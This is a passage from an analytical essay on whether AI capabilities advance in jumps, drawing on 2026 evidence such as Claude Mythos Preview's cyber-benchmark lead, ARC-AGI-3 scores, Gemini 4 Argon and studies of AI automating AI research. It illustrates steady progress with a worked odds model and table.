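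Some of the most striking models of 2026 may have used that room. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and gave it only to selected organizations because it was so good at hacking. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Mythos #3* argued that the model was not a break in the trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed, but that the renewed ability to make models larger was in effect a break. The spending version would predict something close to this, although part of the change was technical, since labs had to learn how to make larger models worth training.

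In October 2026, Google DeepMind similarly credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score on its internal capability index to more compute and organizational investment. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. DeepMind's explanation is useful evidence for the spending version, since the company can see its own budgets and methods. But this is one company's explanation of one model, and "organizational investment" could cover almost anything from hiring to better teamwork.

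The size of Argon's improvement depends on which model it is compared with. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon scored 53 on the firm's index of general ability, 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the last Google model outside the company's cheaper Flash range. The best Flash model had already scored 41, 12 points below Argon, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the same score as Argon. The jump looked large to anyone following only Google's top models, but it mostly brought Google level with its rivals.

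### Was Mythos a jump?

Hacking is one of the few areas where researchers have measured a model's lead over the trend in months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests into a single index. Most of the tests measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw in a program into a working attack. The best scores had risen along a straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

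Some people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally capable, often because they were looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the tests were also too easy to show a jump in capability, because both models scored near the maximum. The gap became obvious only on newer, harder tests.

There is weaker evidence of an abrupt change in the ability to find flaws in the first place. Across 21 large organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities made public was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise may partly reflect spending. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to organizations that searched their own software with Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid for an equally large search. The maintainers of curl, a heavily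 checked piece of software, had already used other AI tools when they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

If the extra searching explains most of the rise, this was also a spending overhang, but in inference compute. The models already had the ability, and the missing input was money to run them on a huge amount of code. The overhang ended within weeks because nobody had to train anything.

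In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. A seven-month lead may be enough to cause serious harm in computer security if defenders are unprepared, but it is a small jump compared with those in the older texts on hardware overhang.

### A leaping score and a steady index

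ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions, shows how quickly a single score can change. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

Broader measures have moved much more evenly. The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, has risen in a nearly straight line since the first reasoning models appeared. It has gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Reasoning more than doubled the speed of progress but didn't cause a sudden jump in the index.

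The two patterns can fit together, because a test measures only a limited range of difficulty. A model far below that range fails almost everything, and one far above it gets almost everything right. In between, a modest gain in ability changes the score a great deal. A common way to describe this is with odds:

**odds of solving a puzzle = e^(ability − difficulty)**

If ability rises at a constant rate, the odds grow by the same factor in each period. To go from 1% to 70.3% in eight months, they have to grow about 3.9-fold every two months:

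| Month in 2026 | Odds of success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.01 | 1% |
| May | 0.04 | 4% |
| July | 0.15 | 13% |
| September | 0.60 | 38% |
| November | 2.37 | 70% |

Only the first and last scores in the table are close to real results. The others show what perfectly steady progress would look like. The score barely changes in the first four months, then rises by 57 points in the next four. All-or-nothing scoring, which was central to the dispute over emergent abilities, can make the rise look even steeper.

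Test designers also choose problems that current models can't solve, or the test would be useless. So a new test usually appears just before scores rise steeply, and it gives developers a good reason to work on whatever it measures. The test setup can affect scores as much as several months of progress. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, the same GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

Ability at such puzzles may still have jumped. An index can hide a real jump in one skill by averaging it with many others, and that jump matters to someone whose job depends on the skill. But a jump on one test is weak evidence of an overhang unless scores on other tests of similar skills, including harder ones, jump at the same time. The combined hacking index provides better evidence than ARC-AGI-3 because it draws on many tests of varying difficulty.

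### AI that does its own research

The largest jump that either literature predicts comes after AI takes over AI research, and evidence from before that point can't fully test the prediction. Models could improve steadily for years while people do the essential work, then improve faster once AI takes over the last important human task. If a software intelligence explosion is possible, smooth progress so far would be weak evidence about when it might begin.

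Researchers can still look for early signs. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, compiled long histories of discoveries and found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities and mathematical results had clearly sped up. It found no appreciable acceleration in the public history of algorithm improvements, which included contests to train a small language model or image classifier as quickly as possible. Language models had helped produce some of the record-breaking entries in those contests.

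METR was puzzled by this, because researchers had reported in January 2026 that a simple model could beat the best known results on all five optimization problems they tried, at very little cost. People may already have been close to the limit in these contests, or the best work may now happen inside companies, which don't publish it. Either way, the public record would not show an acceleration where it matters most.

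The companies' own statements don't settle the question. DeepMind reported in October that it had found no overall speed-up, though AI was automating some parts of research with people still involved. At the end of November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. He meant AI that helps researchers design, train and debug its successors.

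Both statements could be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, a lab might need more help from AI to keep progressing at the same speed. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements. Or the standards may differ, since the safety report had to be based on evidence of an end-to-end effect, while the executive in the interview could be describing how useful the tools feel.

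*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing data on the automation of AI research come mainly from capability tests, which may not show how much of the real work AI is doing. One measure it proposes is the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than people. If a lab's spending on computing for research kept growing while its staff did not, and its progress sped up, that would be more informative than another high test score. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts who met to discuss this automation disagreed about it. Some thought full automation was coming and might bring rapid acceleration, while others saw the use of AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

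Investors are paying for data centres partly because they expect this kind of jump. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called recursive self-improvement a key part of the case for investing in AI. Sekhon admitted that current revenue could not justify the spending, and warned of a possible "air pocket". If investors lose confidence, the spending boom could end before anyone learns whether the jump they expected would happen.

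If they are right, the boom will have supplied the machines for a hardware overhang. The largest known AI data centre, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, 15 to 38 times that of the cluster that trained GPT-4.5. A new method as good as the one behind reasoning models would now have far more hardware to run on than that one had in 2024.
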